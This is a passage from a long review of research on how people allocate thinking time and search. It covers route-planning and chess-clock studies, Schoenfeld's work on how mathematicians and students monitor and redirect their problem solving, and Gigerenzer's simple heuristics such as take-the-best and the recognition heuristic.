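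Players were less efficient at deciding when to stop. The optimal policy stops mainly when the best route is well ahead of the second best, since further clicks are then unlikely to change the choice. It may therefore stop at a mediocre route that is far ahead of the others but keep searching when a good route is only slightly ahead. Players also responded to the size of the lead, but much less strongly than they should have.

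A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses were. Players chose among four paths of five steps each. When the large values were all on the first step, the best strategy was to look at the start of several paths and ignore the rest. When they were all on the last step, it was better to follow one path to the end, even past small losses. When they could be anywhere, it was best to keep switching to whichever path looked most promising. People adapted their search order to each arrangement. A simple rule such as "look two steps ahead" would have done well in some of these games and badly in others.

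In the third experiment, people could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the end of the route, most started there and worked backwards. But when all points were equally variable, they kept to the forward order on 92 per cent of clicks, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal policy. They lost little by doing so, because a strategy that only searches forwards does nearly as well as the optimal one. In seven of the eight versions of the task, the optimal policy, with an allowance for random error, predicted people's clicks better than combinations of familiar shortcuts did.

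The players in these experiments were ordinary volunteers, so the results show that people can adapt their search to a task after brief practice, but not that better decision makers do it more. The game also makes this easier. Every revealed value stays on the screen, and players learn beforehand how gains and losses are distributed, whereas a chess player has to remember the positions already examined and guess which moves could have unexpected results.

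### Costs that fit any behaviour

To compare these players with an optimal policy, the experimenters had to infer from each person's clicks how burdensome that person found clicking. Critics of the allocation view object to this kind of inference because, if theorists can assume any level of burden, almost any behaviour counts as rational and the word no longer separates good allocation from bad. If a chess player fails to check a rival move when the check is worth 0.020, a theorist can say that the effort outweighed the gain for that player. If the player spends ten minutes on a check worth 0.00004, the theorist can say that this player enjoys calculating.

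Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raised versions of this objection. According to one, researchers assume different limits in different areas of psychology, and nothing settles what may count as a limit. Another noted that a person who misuses stated probabilities can always be described as making the best use of distorted ones, and argued that claims about rationality need models whose assumptions are fixed in advance. In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepted the approach as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths presented the approach as a methodological advance that helps explain how people think, why they differ and how they could improve.

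An inferred cost is less arbitrary if it has to predict choices that were not used to infer it. The route-planning experiments applied this test, and also checked whether the optimal policy matched the order of people's clicks. Changing the cost of clicking can alter the order the policy predicts only to a limited degree. It is better to measure the cost separately, as Russek and colleagues did for time on the chess clock.

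They sorted positions by the time a player had left, T, and by the advantage on the board, U, and counted how often players in each group went on to win. Call this winning rate V(T, U). The cost of spending t seconds is then the fall in the winning rate when the clock has t fewer seconds on it and the position is the same:

cost = V(T, U) − V(T − t, U)

If, for example, players in an even position won 48 per cent of the time with two minutes left and 45 per cent with 90 seconds left, thinking for 30 seconds would lower their chance of winning by three percentage points. The thinking would be worthwhile only if it led to a move good enough to make up for that loss. Russek and colleagues counted only positions in which the opponent still had plenty of time, to separate the effect of a player's own clock from that of the opponent's.

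The shape of this cost determines how thinking time should change with the benefit. If every second cost the same, the longest time worth spending would rise in a straight line with the benefit. The measured cost instead rose faster and faster as players used more time, and it was higher when they had less time left. A simple formula with both properties is

cost = a(t/T)<sup>b</sup>

where a is positive and b is greater than 1. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the longest time worth spending:

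t = T(ΔU/a)<sup>1/b</sup>

If b is 2, the time worth spending on a move doubles when the benefit quadruples or when the time on the clock doubles. As predicted, players' thinking times rose steeply with the benefit at first and then more gently, and they responded more to the benefit in games with more time. The winning rates that determine the cost contain no information about how long players thought about each move, so the predictions could have been wrong.

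It did fail in some respects. Players moved slowest in the middle of the game, although the measured downside of using clock time implies that they should move faster and faster as their clocks run down. Their early moves may have been quick because many knew the opening by heart. Players also thought for different lengths of time in different time controls, even with the same time left, the same advantage and the same benefit from thinking. Under the optimal policy, they would have thought for the same length of time.

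The measurement only partly answers the objection. It captures what players lose by using up clock time but not mental effort or fatigue, so a theorist could still attribute any remaining mismatch to those. Russek and colleagues also had to choose a number to convert the engine's calculating time into human thinking time before they could predict average times. Other explanations also fit part of the pattern. In many tasks, response times level off as the number of options or the difficulty increases. This could produce the same curve even if players were not sensitive to the clock, but it would not explain why they think longer in slower games.

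### Thinking about whether to think

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. A player who used the normal-curve formula to calculate the value of each check would run out of time long before making a move, and deciding whether that calculation was worthwhile would require another one. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied this problem for computer programs. Planning how to solve a problem can make the solution much more efficient but leaves less time to solve it, so they looked for the best division of time between the two.

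Someone who uses a simple rule to decide how to think can avoid most of this effort. One such rule, proposed in early work on rational metareasoning, is to estimate how much the next step of thought would improve the decision if the choice had to follow immediately, and to stop if that gain doesn't justify the effort. Following this rule can mean stopping too soon. Suppose the player with a favoured move worth 0.60 needs ten steps to learn the true value of the uncertain rival, and each step resolves a tenth of the variance and takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.001. The first step alone is worth only about 0.0008, so a player following the rule would stop. All ten steps together are worth 0.020 and take effort equivalent to a loss of 0.010, so the player should take them. In the route-planning experiments, a policy based on this rule generally earned fewer points than the optimal one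 and predicted people's behaviour poorly.

People can also learn beforehand when thinking tends to help. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, proposed that a program could analyse its past attempts at solving problems in its spare time, and later use what it learned to decide quickly when to think. Chess players similarly train themselves to spot critical positions, where a mistake would be serious and a long think is justified. Russek and colleagues report that Sunde and colleagues, using a smaller set of professional games, found that thinking time was related to the complexity of the position, the gap between the two best moves and the time left. A player could get a rough impression of all three without calculating very far.

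If experts allocate their time this way, they depend on recognition for that too. A player who recognizes a familiar pattern can see a good move, and can also see when the obvious move is dangerous and needs checking. Better allocation would then be a benefit of pattern knowledge rather than a separate source of skill. Nobody has yet shown which cues chess players use to decide how long to think, or whether teaching those cues to weaker players would improve their results.

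## How expert mathematicians monitor and redirect their search

A chess player divides the available time among many moves, while a mathematician may spend an hour or a month on a single problem and has to divide that time among different approaches to it. A bad approach usually produces more and more algebra rather than failing outright, so the solver has to keep deciding whether the likely gain from continuing, known as the value of computation, still justifies the time. Alan Schoenfeld, an American researcher in mathematics education, uses the term "monitoring and control" for keeping track of how the work is going and changing direction when it is going badly. He argues that people often fail at problems they know enough to solve because they never reconsider their first idea.

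### Timelines of a solution

Schoenfeld recorded people working on unfamiliar problems, typically for up to 20 minutes. An early report, *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (1981), describes how he analysed the recordings. He sorted the solver's work into six activities: reading the problem, analysing it (working out what it asks and simplifying it), exploring related problems for ideas, planning a solution, implementing the plan and verifying the result. A timeline then shows which activity the solver was doing at each minute. Researchers have since used the same categories to code the written reasoning of language models.

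In a talk called *Learning to Think Mathematically*, Schoenfeld described two students who had to choose the three points on a circle that form the triangle with the largest area, and to justify their answer. They correctly guessed that the triangle should be equilateral, then began to compute its area and were still doing so twenty minutes later. When Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

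An equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 1 has an area of 3√3/4, or about 1.30. Calculating this area does not prove that every other inscribed triangle is smaller. It would have helped more to ask what happens when one corner moves. If the other two corners stay fixed, the triangle is largest when the third is as far as possible from the side between them, which makes the two remaining sides equal. So whenever two sides are unequal, moving the corner between them can enlarge the triangle. Only an equilateral triangle cannot be enlarged this way, so the largest triangle must be equilateral. The students needed to make a control decision right after their guess, before they started a long calculation whose result they had no use for.

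Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to think mathematically*, reports that in about 60 per cent of the solution attempts in his collection of more than 100 recordings, high school and college students quickly chose an approach and pursued it to the end. If the first choice was wrong, they were certain to fail.

Ordinary schoolwork hides this habit because students working through a chapter on quadratic equations already know to use the quadratic formula. Students also learn from schoolwork to expect short problems. Schoenfeld asked students in 12 high school classes how long a typical homework problem should take, and the average answer was 2.2 minutes. They thought it reasonable to spend 11.7 minutes on a problem before deciding it was impossible. Paying too little attention to whether the work is making progress can lead a student to give up too soon, after 12 minutes, or to persist too long,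 for 20.

Schoenfeld contrasts these students with a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half the time trying to understand the problem, and started carrying out a solution only once he was sure of his direction. He often commented on his own progress. After saying "I don't know exactly where to start here", he analysed the problem for another two minutes. Later he said that he needed only one particular technique to finish, and then used it.

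The mathematician had many ideas that would have led nowhere, but he dropped them before they took up much time. He solved the problem, while the vast majority of students did not, even though most of the students had more of the necessary facts and procedures readily available at the start. He considered many approaches but pursued few. The students who stuck to their first idea considered fewer approaches but put more effort into a bad one.

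### One inequality, seven students

An experiment in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) shows more precisely at what point solvers make such decisions. Seven university students of science and mathematics took a five-problem test, worked through 20 practice problems over two weeks and took a second test. Four of them, chosen at random, learned five general strategies, such as drawing a diagram or first solving a similar problem with fewer variables. The other three spent the same time on the same problems and saw the same solutions, but without any explanation of the strategies.

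One problem on the second test was to prove that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16

The easier approach is to treat the left side as a product of four factors of the form (x² + 1)/x. Since (x − 1)² cannot be negative, x² + 1 is at least 2x, so each factor is at least 2 and their product is at least 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Multiplying out the brackets is tempting but harder, because it gives 16 terms whose sum must then be shown to be at least 16pqrs.

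Every five minutes, the experimenter told the students to stop, look over their work and decide whether to continue in the same direction. The students who had learned the strategies were also told to look at a list of them. The table shows how many test problems each student solved completely, and what each did with the inequality.

| Student | Taught the strategies? | Solved on first test | Solved on second test | Work on the inequality |
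|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2 | 2 | Saw the easier approach within seconds but did not complete the proof |
| B | No | 1 | 2 | Kept to complicated algebra past the third prompt; not solved |
| C | No | 2 | 1 | Kept to complicated algebra past the third prompt; not solved |
| D | Yes | 2 | 5 | Tried two variables for about 8 minutes, then one; solved |
| E | Yes | 0 | 2 | Went through the list of strategies; solved by the first prompt |
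| F | Yes | 2 | 4 | Did complicated algebra until the first prompt, then changed approach; solved |
| G | Yes | 0 | 2 | Spent about 8 minutes trying to disprove the inequality; not solved |

Student F had the list of strategies in view and knew how to use the right one, but did not think of it until prompted. Another student was well into an incorrect solution to a pair of equations when a prompt came. The student then remembered to draw a diagram and solved the problem easily. Schoenfeld believes that the taught students would have failed on several problems without the prompts.

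Students B and C carried on with their algebra despite three prompts to reconsider. They may not have known what else to try, in which case better monitoring alone would not have helped. Student A is a clearer example of poor control, because she knew a suitable method and did not use it. She reduced the problem to one variable almost at once, but then tried to prove the result by induction, a method for whole numbers, although the variable could be any positive number. She kept at this until the third prompt. When asked afterwards what she would do if her answer were not good enough, she said she could find the minimum by calculus, which would have worked.

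The four taught students solved 4 of 20 problems on the first test and 13 of 20 on the second. The other three solved 5 of 15 on each test. Every taught student gained more than every untaught one, which would happen by chance once in 35 times if the teaching had no effect. But both groups received the prompts, so the experiment tested the teaching of strategies, not control.

### Twelve mathematicians

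Schoenfeld regards his mathematician as relatively typical of experts, but one timeline is not enough to establish that. Carlson and Bloom (2005) observed 12 mathematicians working on four problems and divided the work into four phases: orientation (making sense of the problem), planning, executing and checking. The mathematicians cycled through these phases. For example, if a check showed that an approach had failed, they could return to planning and try another.

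Carlson and Bloom also noticed a smaller cycle of conjecture, test and evaluation, in which the mathematicians imagined an approach, played it out mentally and then accepted or rejected it. This lets a solver discard a bad idea before writing anything down, with far less effort than a student who discovers the problem after several pages of algebra. The mathematicians' good decisions seemed to come from a large store of well-connected knowledge and from their ability to manage their emotions as they worked. The study describes how mathematicians work, but because it had no students for comparison, it can't show which of their habits make them better problem solvers.

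Not all mathematicians work this way. Annie and John Selden describe a pilot study by Thomas DeFranco of eight mathematicians with doctorates, many of whom neither solved the problems nor monitored their work as Schoenfeld had described. DeFranco (1996) distinguishes specialists in a body of mathematical knowledge from experts in solving problems. Schoenfeld's definition of a problem-solving expert includes skill at control, which involves monitoring, along with knowledge, strategies and certain beliefs about mathematics. The claim that such experts monitor their work well is therefore partly true by definition. It is informative only if people who monitor well also solve more problems. DeFranco's pilot loosely fits that pattern, since many of the mathematicians did neither.

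The recordings may also give a distorted picture of monitoring. Schoenfeld trained the seven students in his experiment to talk aloud, which has the same drawbacks as it had with de Groot's chess players. A professor used to explaining mathematics to a class may voice doubts about an approach more readily than a student does. This affects the share of students who stuck to one approach less than it affects a count of comments, because a change of approach is visible in the work itself. Still, having to keep talking might make it harder for a student to reconsider an approach.

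### Teaching students to change direction

The best-controlled evidence that teaching people to choose between approaches can help comes from a simpler task, integration. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes an experiment in a calculus class taught by someone else. Integration has fewer than a dozen important techniques, and most students can use each one when told to, but they have more trouble choosing between them. For example, the integral of x/(x² − 9) takes one line with the substitution u = x² − 9, but much longer with partial fractions or a trigonometric substitution.

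Half of a class studying integration received a guide to choosing a technique, based on how experts choose, and the other half studied as usual with textbook exercises. The students with the guide studied for 7.1 hours on average, compared with 8.8 for the others, and scored significantly higher on a test, although the guide did not train them in the techniques themselves. However, choosing a method for a short integral is easier than deciding when to abandon one halfway through a long problem.

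Schoenfeld's university problem-solving courses taught students to monitor their own work. Students spent about a third of class time working in small groups while he walked around the room. At any moment he might ask them what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they had no answers. Later they began to discuss the questions before he arrived, and this became a habit after most of a semester.

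After the course, students stuck to one approach regardless of progress in fewer than 20 per cent of their solution attempts, compared with about 60 per cent before it, and they solved more problems. One pair's first two approaches were no better than those of many untrained students, but they abandoned both in time to try a third. The first began with an unjustified assumption, and they noticed the mistake within a few minutes. The second led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation before one of them said that they were getting nowhere and should start again. They then found a solution quickly.

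This comparison of students before and after the course can't separate the effect of Schoenfeld's questions from the effect of a semester's practice. In the 1982 article he reports that his students also improved relative to a control group, both in solving problems and in thinking of plausible approaches, but he gives no figures. The course taught problem-solving strategies as well as monitoring, so even a large advantage over the control group would not show that better monitoring produced the improvement.

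Frank Lester, Joe Garofalo and Diana Kroll tried similar teaching with two classes of 12- and 13-year-olds. Over 12 weeks, the teacher spent about 16 hours monitoring the pupils' work, encouraging them to discuss how they were solving problems, and demonstrating good control. According to Schoenfeld, they concluded that control develops alongside an understanding of the mathematics and is best taught within a particular subject. The teacher found it hard to keep this up when pupils were struggling with the basic material.

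### How far control depends on knowledge

If experts' control over their search develops along with their knowledge of a subject, they may change direction well mainly because they know more. Research on physics suggests that experts hardly need to change direction on routine problems. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) found that experts tend to work forward from what is given, while novices tend to work backward from what they have to find.

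Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, and the problem is to find how far it travels. An expert working forward first finds the final speed, 10 metres per second, then the average speed, 5 metres per second, and then the distance, 25 metres. A novice working backward looks for an equation that contains distance, sees that they need the average speed to use it, and looks for another equation to calculate that. Working forward is safe only for someone who knows which quantities will be useful. Someone without that knowledge could calculate for a long time without getting closer to the answer, as the students with the triangle did.

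Larkin and colleagues attribute this skill to recognition, as Simon did in chess. Mathematicians show a similar skill on familiar types of problem. When Schoenfeld asked people to prove that if 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 is prime then n is prime, a typical expert said immediately that the proof had to be by contradiction, while many students had no idea where to begin. The long analysis and frequent changes of direction in Schoenfeld's timeline are therefore characteristic of a mathematician working on an unfamiliar problem.

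It is hard to tell from recordings of people solving problems whether they lack knowledge or control. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a report on physics research, notes that such records do not easily reveal differences in what experts and novices know. It also concludes that gaps in novices' knowledge sometimes prevent them from making the key inferences a problem requires. A timeline looks the same whether a student never considers another approach or silently considers it and finds nothing else to try.

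Training in control may also change knowledge. Schoenfeld and Herrmann asked students to sort mathematical problems by similarity before and after an intensive month-long course in problem solving. Before the course, students grouped problems by the words and objects in them. Afterwards they sorted them more as experts did, by the principles or methods needed to solve them. A student who sees which method a problem calls for is less likely to start in the wrong direction, and so has less need to change approach.

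The mathematician solved the two-part problem with fewer of the relevant facts at hand, which is evidence that knowledge of the specific topic is not enough to explain the difference. But his years of experience with other mathematics could have taught him what a promising approach looks like and how soon it should begin to produce results.

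## The simple-heuristics view: when less information predicts better

On the allocation view, people stop gathering information because it takes time and effort that they could use elsewhere. If it took neither, they should use all the information they can get. I. J. Good, who had suggested treating calculation as a decision problem, argued in 1967 that it is irrational to have observations and not use them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues disagree. On their simple-heuristics view, people predicting an uncertain outcome from limited experience can often do better by ignoring some of the information, even if using it takes no effort.

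A heuristic here is a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) distinguish two reasons for using one. The usual reason is an accuracy-effort trade-off, in which people accept a less accurate answer to save effort. The other is a less-is-more effect, in which further information or computation makes the answer worse, so stopping early saves effort and improves accuracy. Whether a heuristic succeeds depends on how well it suits the environment, a match they call ecological rationality, so they do not claim that less information is always better.

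### Take-the-best

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses cues, which are facts that point towards one answer or the other. The amount of search is the number of cues a person examines. The rule has three steps:

1. Compare the two options on the cue with the highest validity, then on the next highest, and so on.
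2. Stop at the first cue on which they differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

If no cue separates the options, the person guesses. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong answers the cue gives in past comparisons where the options differed on it.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with 1987 data on homelessness in American cities. Its table lists six cues in order of validity, starting with rent control at 0.90. A 1 means the cue points to more homelessness.

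| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the first cue does not separate them. The second cue does, because Chicago has fewer vacant homes. Someone using take-the-best stops there and correctly picks Chicago. For Chicago and New York, the rule wrongly picks New York on the first cue, because only New York has rent control, but Chicago has the higher rate. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, so this comparison takes all six. Across the six possible pairs of these cities, the rule gives five right answers and needs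 two cues per pair on average.

Tallying, also known as Dawes's rule, instead counts the cues in favour of each city. Los Angeles has six, New York five, Chicago four and New Orleans three, so tallying makes the same single mistake, but it uses all six cues every time. A third method, the weighted sum, also adds up all the cues but gives more weight to the better ones. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) still treats these three as the canonical theories and compares new ones with them.

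### The 20 data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared such methods in 1999 on 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. Each method learned from half of the objects in a set. The researchers then tested it on that half to measure fit, and on the other half to measure prediction of new cases.

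They also tested multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit the data, and Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but looks up cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
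| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones. Take-the-best fell by only four points and was slightly more accurate than regression on the new cases, using less than a third of the cues. Experienced decision theorists asked by Gigerenzer's group to guess the result had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

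Other methods are harder for take-the-best to beat. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that it came within three percentage points of a Bayesian network, a much more complex method that estimates how the cues depend on one another. The network needed days of computing time. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared methods for judging which German city is larger. They found that a neural network and other complex methods did better than take-the-best once they had learned from more than about 40 per cent of the cities. But the test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that fit known cases closely. When Brighton tested only new cities in 2006, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

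Take-the-best needs few cues per decision, but somebody must first learn which cues are best. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, cite the objection that learning this order takes a vast amount of computation. A chess master's memorized openings likewise depend on work done beforehand. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that the cue order need not be perfect. In the German city problem, the order that best fitted the known cities predicted new ones less well than the simple order by validity.

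### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain why a method can fit known cases well and predict new ones badly by dividing its expected squared error into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's answers are from the truth on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the answers change from one sample to another. Noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict. (Satopää and colleagues used "noise" for random error in the forecasts themselves, which is closer to variance here.)

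Suppose two travellers want to know the average April temperature in a city, which is 10 °C. One ignores all reports from the city and assumes it is 12 °C, as it is at home. The other averages the temperatures on several randomly chosen April days, when daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 6 °C. The first estimate has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. The second has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 6²/4 = 9 with four days of data and 6²/16 = 2.25 with sixteen. On average, ignoring the reports gives a better estimate than averaging four of them, but a worse one than averaging sixteen.

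Flexible methods can fit a sample closely but predict new cases poorly. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends a curve could have, the more closely it matched the sampled days. Predictions for other days improved only up to a fairly simple curve and then got worse, because the more flexible curves also followed accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting.

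Regression can overfit in the same way when it estimates many weights from a few cases and adjusts them for overlap between cues. Take-the-best treats each cue separately. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that its advantage must come from lower variance, because almost all the rival methods are flexible enough to reproduce any of its answers. They tested this by comparing take-the-best with a version that recalculates the validity of each remaining cue for the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another, and variance explained nearly all of the difference in both.

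The heuristic did worse in an environment that should suit it, where the cues were non-compensatory. This means each cue matters more than all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A person who knows the right order loses nothing by stopping at the first cue that separates the options, because the later cues could never reverse the answer. But someone who has to learn the order from a small sample can still get it wrong. Only 4 of the 20 real data sets had this structure. When many similarly useful cues are available, counting or weighing them all tends to work better.

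Whether ignoring information helps also depends on the amount of experience. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100. If people learn as these methods do, beginners gain the most from ignoring information, and specialists who have seen thousands of cases can use more of it.

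### The recognition heuristic

The recognition heuristic needs even less information than take-the-best. It applies when a person recognizes only one of two options and recognized options tend to score higher. The person then picks the recognized option as the higher one without looking for more information. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, and so did all of the Germans. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio.

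Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out when knowing less should help. Suppose a test covers all pairs from N cities, of which a person recognizes n. Let α be the chance that the recognized city is larger when the person recognizes only one, and β the chance of a right answer when the person recognizes both and has to use other knowledge. If the person guesses when neither is familiar, the expected share of right answers is

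f(n) = [2αn(N − n) + βn(n − 1) + ½(N − n)(N − n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Their example has three sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. The youngest has heard of none of the cities and gets 50 per cent right by guessing. The eldest has heard of all 100 and gets 60 per cent. The middle sister has heard of 50. Of the 4,950 pairs, she recognizes one city in 2,500, both in 1,225 and neither in 1,225, so her expected number of right answers is

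2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.6 + 1,225 × 0.5 = 3,347.5

or 67.6 per cent. The best score under these assumptions is 68.1 per cent, for someone who recognizes 60 cities.

The formula gives a less-is-more effect whenever α is greater than β, so there is no such effect for an expert whose knowledge is more reliable than recognition. The eldest sister does worse because she can no longer tell which 50 names she knew before she started studying, not simply because she has learned more. If she could remember them, she could pick the city she already knew in the 2,500 mixed pairs and use her other knowledge in the remaining 2,450. She would then get 70.1 per cent right, more than the middle sister, provided that her other knowledge is equally reliable within both groups of cities.

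In reality, α and β change as people learn. Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated this with a program that learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with the one Americans know best. Even when the program had two good cues about every city it recognized, it did worse after learning all 83 than after learning 23. With nine cues, the effect was much weaker but did not disappear.

The effects in people were small. Fifty-two students in Chicago got 71.4 per cent right when comparing the largest German cities with each other and 71.1 per cent when comparing the largest American ones. They knew far more about American cities, so the near-equal scores are surprising, but a difference of 0.3 points is no evidence that knowing less made them more accurate. In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich saw the names of American cities repeatedly over four weeks. As unfamiliar names became familiar,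 the residents' accuracy on a set of repeated questions fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

People chose the recognized city in about 90 per cent of the pairs where they could apply the rule, and in 92 per cent in a second experiment, even though the participants in that experiment had learned facts that pointed to the other city. These results do not prove that people ignored everything else, because other knowledge often favours the recognized city too. Bröder and Newell describe a later study, in conditions ideal for the heuristic, in which additional knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants.

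### Who uses simple rules well

Gigerenzer calls a person's collection of heuristics an adaptive toolbox. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* stresses that the toolbox is not a metaphor for general cognitive ability. Whether more able people choose better among their heuristics is a separate question. The first well-developed account of such choices predicts that more able people should need simple heuristics less.

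John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this account in experiments published in 1988 and a 1993 book. They proposed that people weigh a strategy's accuracy against its effort, and measured effort by counting elementary mental steps. For Chicago and New Orleans, take-the-best requires reading four cue values and making two comparisons, while a weighted sum requires reading 12 values and doing 12 multiplications, ten additions and one comparison. People in their experiments searched differently when time was short or when some attributes mattered much more than others, as the account predicts.

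Counting steps can be a misleading measure of effort, because a strategy that searches less may have harder steps. Take-the-best uses less information than tallying, but Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people took longer to use it and did worse with it under time pressure. Focusing on one cue and ignoring the rest takes attention. The result reversed when a different layout made the right cue easier to find.

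Arndt Bröder ran a game in which players chose between companies' shares and paid to uncover facts about each company. Players whose choices fitted take-the-best scored slightly higher on an intelligence test, whereas people with more cognitive ability should rely less on simple rules if such rules mainly save effort. Bröder then noticed that the expected payoff from take-the-best in this game was about 10 per cent higher. In two further experiments, published in 2003, users of the rule again scored slightly higher on intelligence in environments where it produced higher payoffs.

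In another experiment, some players also had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits. Only 26 per cent of them used take-the-best, compared with 60 per cent of the undistracted players, although take-the-best again had a slight advantage. The distracted players could still combine several cues. Bröder and Newell conclude that the difficult part is working out which strategy suits the environment, not carrying it out. Their conclusion applies to fairly simple choices with all the facts on a screen. When people had to recall the facts from memory, distraction made them use take-the-best more.

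Ability may therefore help people recognize when they can safely ignore information. Many people start by gathering too much. In one experiment that Bröder and Newell describe, 38 per cent of participants kept buying a useless fact. Across 11 experimental conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (a correlation of 0.83), but many people in every condition used the less profitable strategy. When the payoffs changed after 80 decisions, most people kept their old strategy, even after a hint.

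Feedback helps people choose a strategy in a new task. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked people to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, and for the other a weighted sum of the cues did. At first, only about 30 per cent of choices in both groups fitted take-the-best. With feedback, such choices became more common in the first group and less common in the second. In their theory, published in 2006, people expect each strategy to do more or less well, use the more promising ones more often and revise their expectations with experience.

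Mata, Schooler and Rieskamp (2007) found that older adults looked up less information and used simpler strategies than younger adults, and that differences in reasoning ability helped explain this. Both groups still adjusted their strategies to the environment. Simpler rules were associated with lower ability in this study but with higher ability in Bröder's game, so it is hard to judge a person's ability from their use of a simple rule without knowing whether the rule suits the task.

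### Down-weighting instead of discarding

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can predict better than regression, but they argue that combining all the information with suitable prior expectations is a better way to avoid overfitting than discarding information. In the temperature example, a third traveller could take the midpoint between 12 °C and the average of the reports. This halves the bias to 1 and cuts the variance to a quarter. The squared error is then 3.25 with four days of data and 1.56 with sixteen, lower than either of the other travellers' errors in both cases.

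The same approach works for cues. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

Σ(y − ŷ)² + θΣw²

where y is the correct answer and ŷ the answer the weights predict. The first sum is the error on known cases. The second is a penalty for large weights, which has the same effect as a prior belief that the weights are small. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink.

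Parpart and colleagues' version also assumes that a person knows which way each cue points, and its weights get closer to equal as they shrink. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which option wins, so with an infinitely strong prior the method gives the same answers as tallying. A second model has a prior against overlap between cues. When that prior is infinitely strong, the model becomes either take-the-best or tallying, depending on how it combines the cues. The heuristics and regression are thus opposite ends of the same scale.

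Parpart and colleagues tested methods along the whole scale on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used. A method between the two extremes predicted best on every data set, whatever the number of training cases. When the direction of each cue was known beforehand, even ordinary regression predicted better than tallying. So regression had done worse than tallying in earlier tests partly because it estimated the wrong direction for some cues.

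A simple rule can still predict better than regression. But Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim, that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort, does not hold if a person can set the prior well. A poor prior can increase error. If the average at home were 20 °C instead of 12, the third traveller's squared error with four days of data would be 27.25, three times that of averaging the reports. A person with little experience may not know how much to trust their prior expectations, and a simple rule that suits the environment avoids the need to estimate this.

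How often people discard information is also uncertain. Parpart and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all of it in a way that resembles a heuristic. Choices alone can be poor evidence, since take-the-best and tallying gave the same answer for every pair of cities in the homelessness example. Response times are more informative. In a reanalysis that Bröder and Newell describe, people whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when the strategy required recalling more cues to find one that separated the options. At least some of them probably stopped searching at that cue.

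## Does more thinking time improve decisions?

The four views differ on what people gain by thinking longer. If an expert's first idea is usually the best, extra time should add little. If experts choose better because they look further ahead, extra time should help them at least as much as it helps weaker players. In both chess and medicine, people's slower decisions tend to be worse than their faster ones, but the extra thinking may not be the cause.

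### Why slow decisions look worse

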